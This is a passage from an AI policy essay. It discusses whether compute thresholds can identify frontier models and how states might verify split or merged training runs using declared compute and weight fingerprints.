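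Ball's point about small models is harder to answer. If an 8-billion-parameter model can match what was once the best model in the world, its compute is a poor guide to what it can do, and the combined compute of several such models is an even worse one. But Ball doesn't propose a better way to choose which models to examine. He wants governments to build institutions that can cope with AI they don't control, and those institutions would still have to decide where to look first. He accepts thresholds as a rough, temporary way to identify the next models from a few leading companies. A rule based on who did the training fits that purpose better than one that adds up the training compute of models from unrelated developers.

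### Verification between states

A common plan is much harder to prove when the two cooperating developers are in different countries. Suppose one government can see runs totalling 8×10^24 FLOP and the other can see runs totalling 4×10^24, so neither sees a total above 10^25. Neither government can demand contracts from the company in the other country, and the merge itself leaves almost no trace.

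Erben and colleagues list several ways a regulator can check training runs. It can compare an estimate based on chip-hours with one based on the model's size and training data. Across 23 pairs of such estimates, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The regulator can also track large computing clusters, require cloud companies to identify big customers, and protect whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

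An agreement between states should therefore rely on the distinct count, which doesn't require proof of anyone's intentions. For each large run, a state could declare the compute and a digital fingerprint of the weights the run started from. Inspectors could compare fingerprints to tell whether two branches came from the same base, without seeing the weights themselves. If the fingerprints matched, they could ask about a possible merge while the branches were still in training.

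This works only if states declare their runs, and splitting makes an undeclared run easier to hide. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak. If a developer achieves 40% of that, a branch of 4×10^24 FLOP needs about 1,000 chips for four months. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and the largest clusters have over 100,000. Inspectors who watched only clusters that large would miss the branch.
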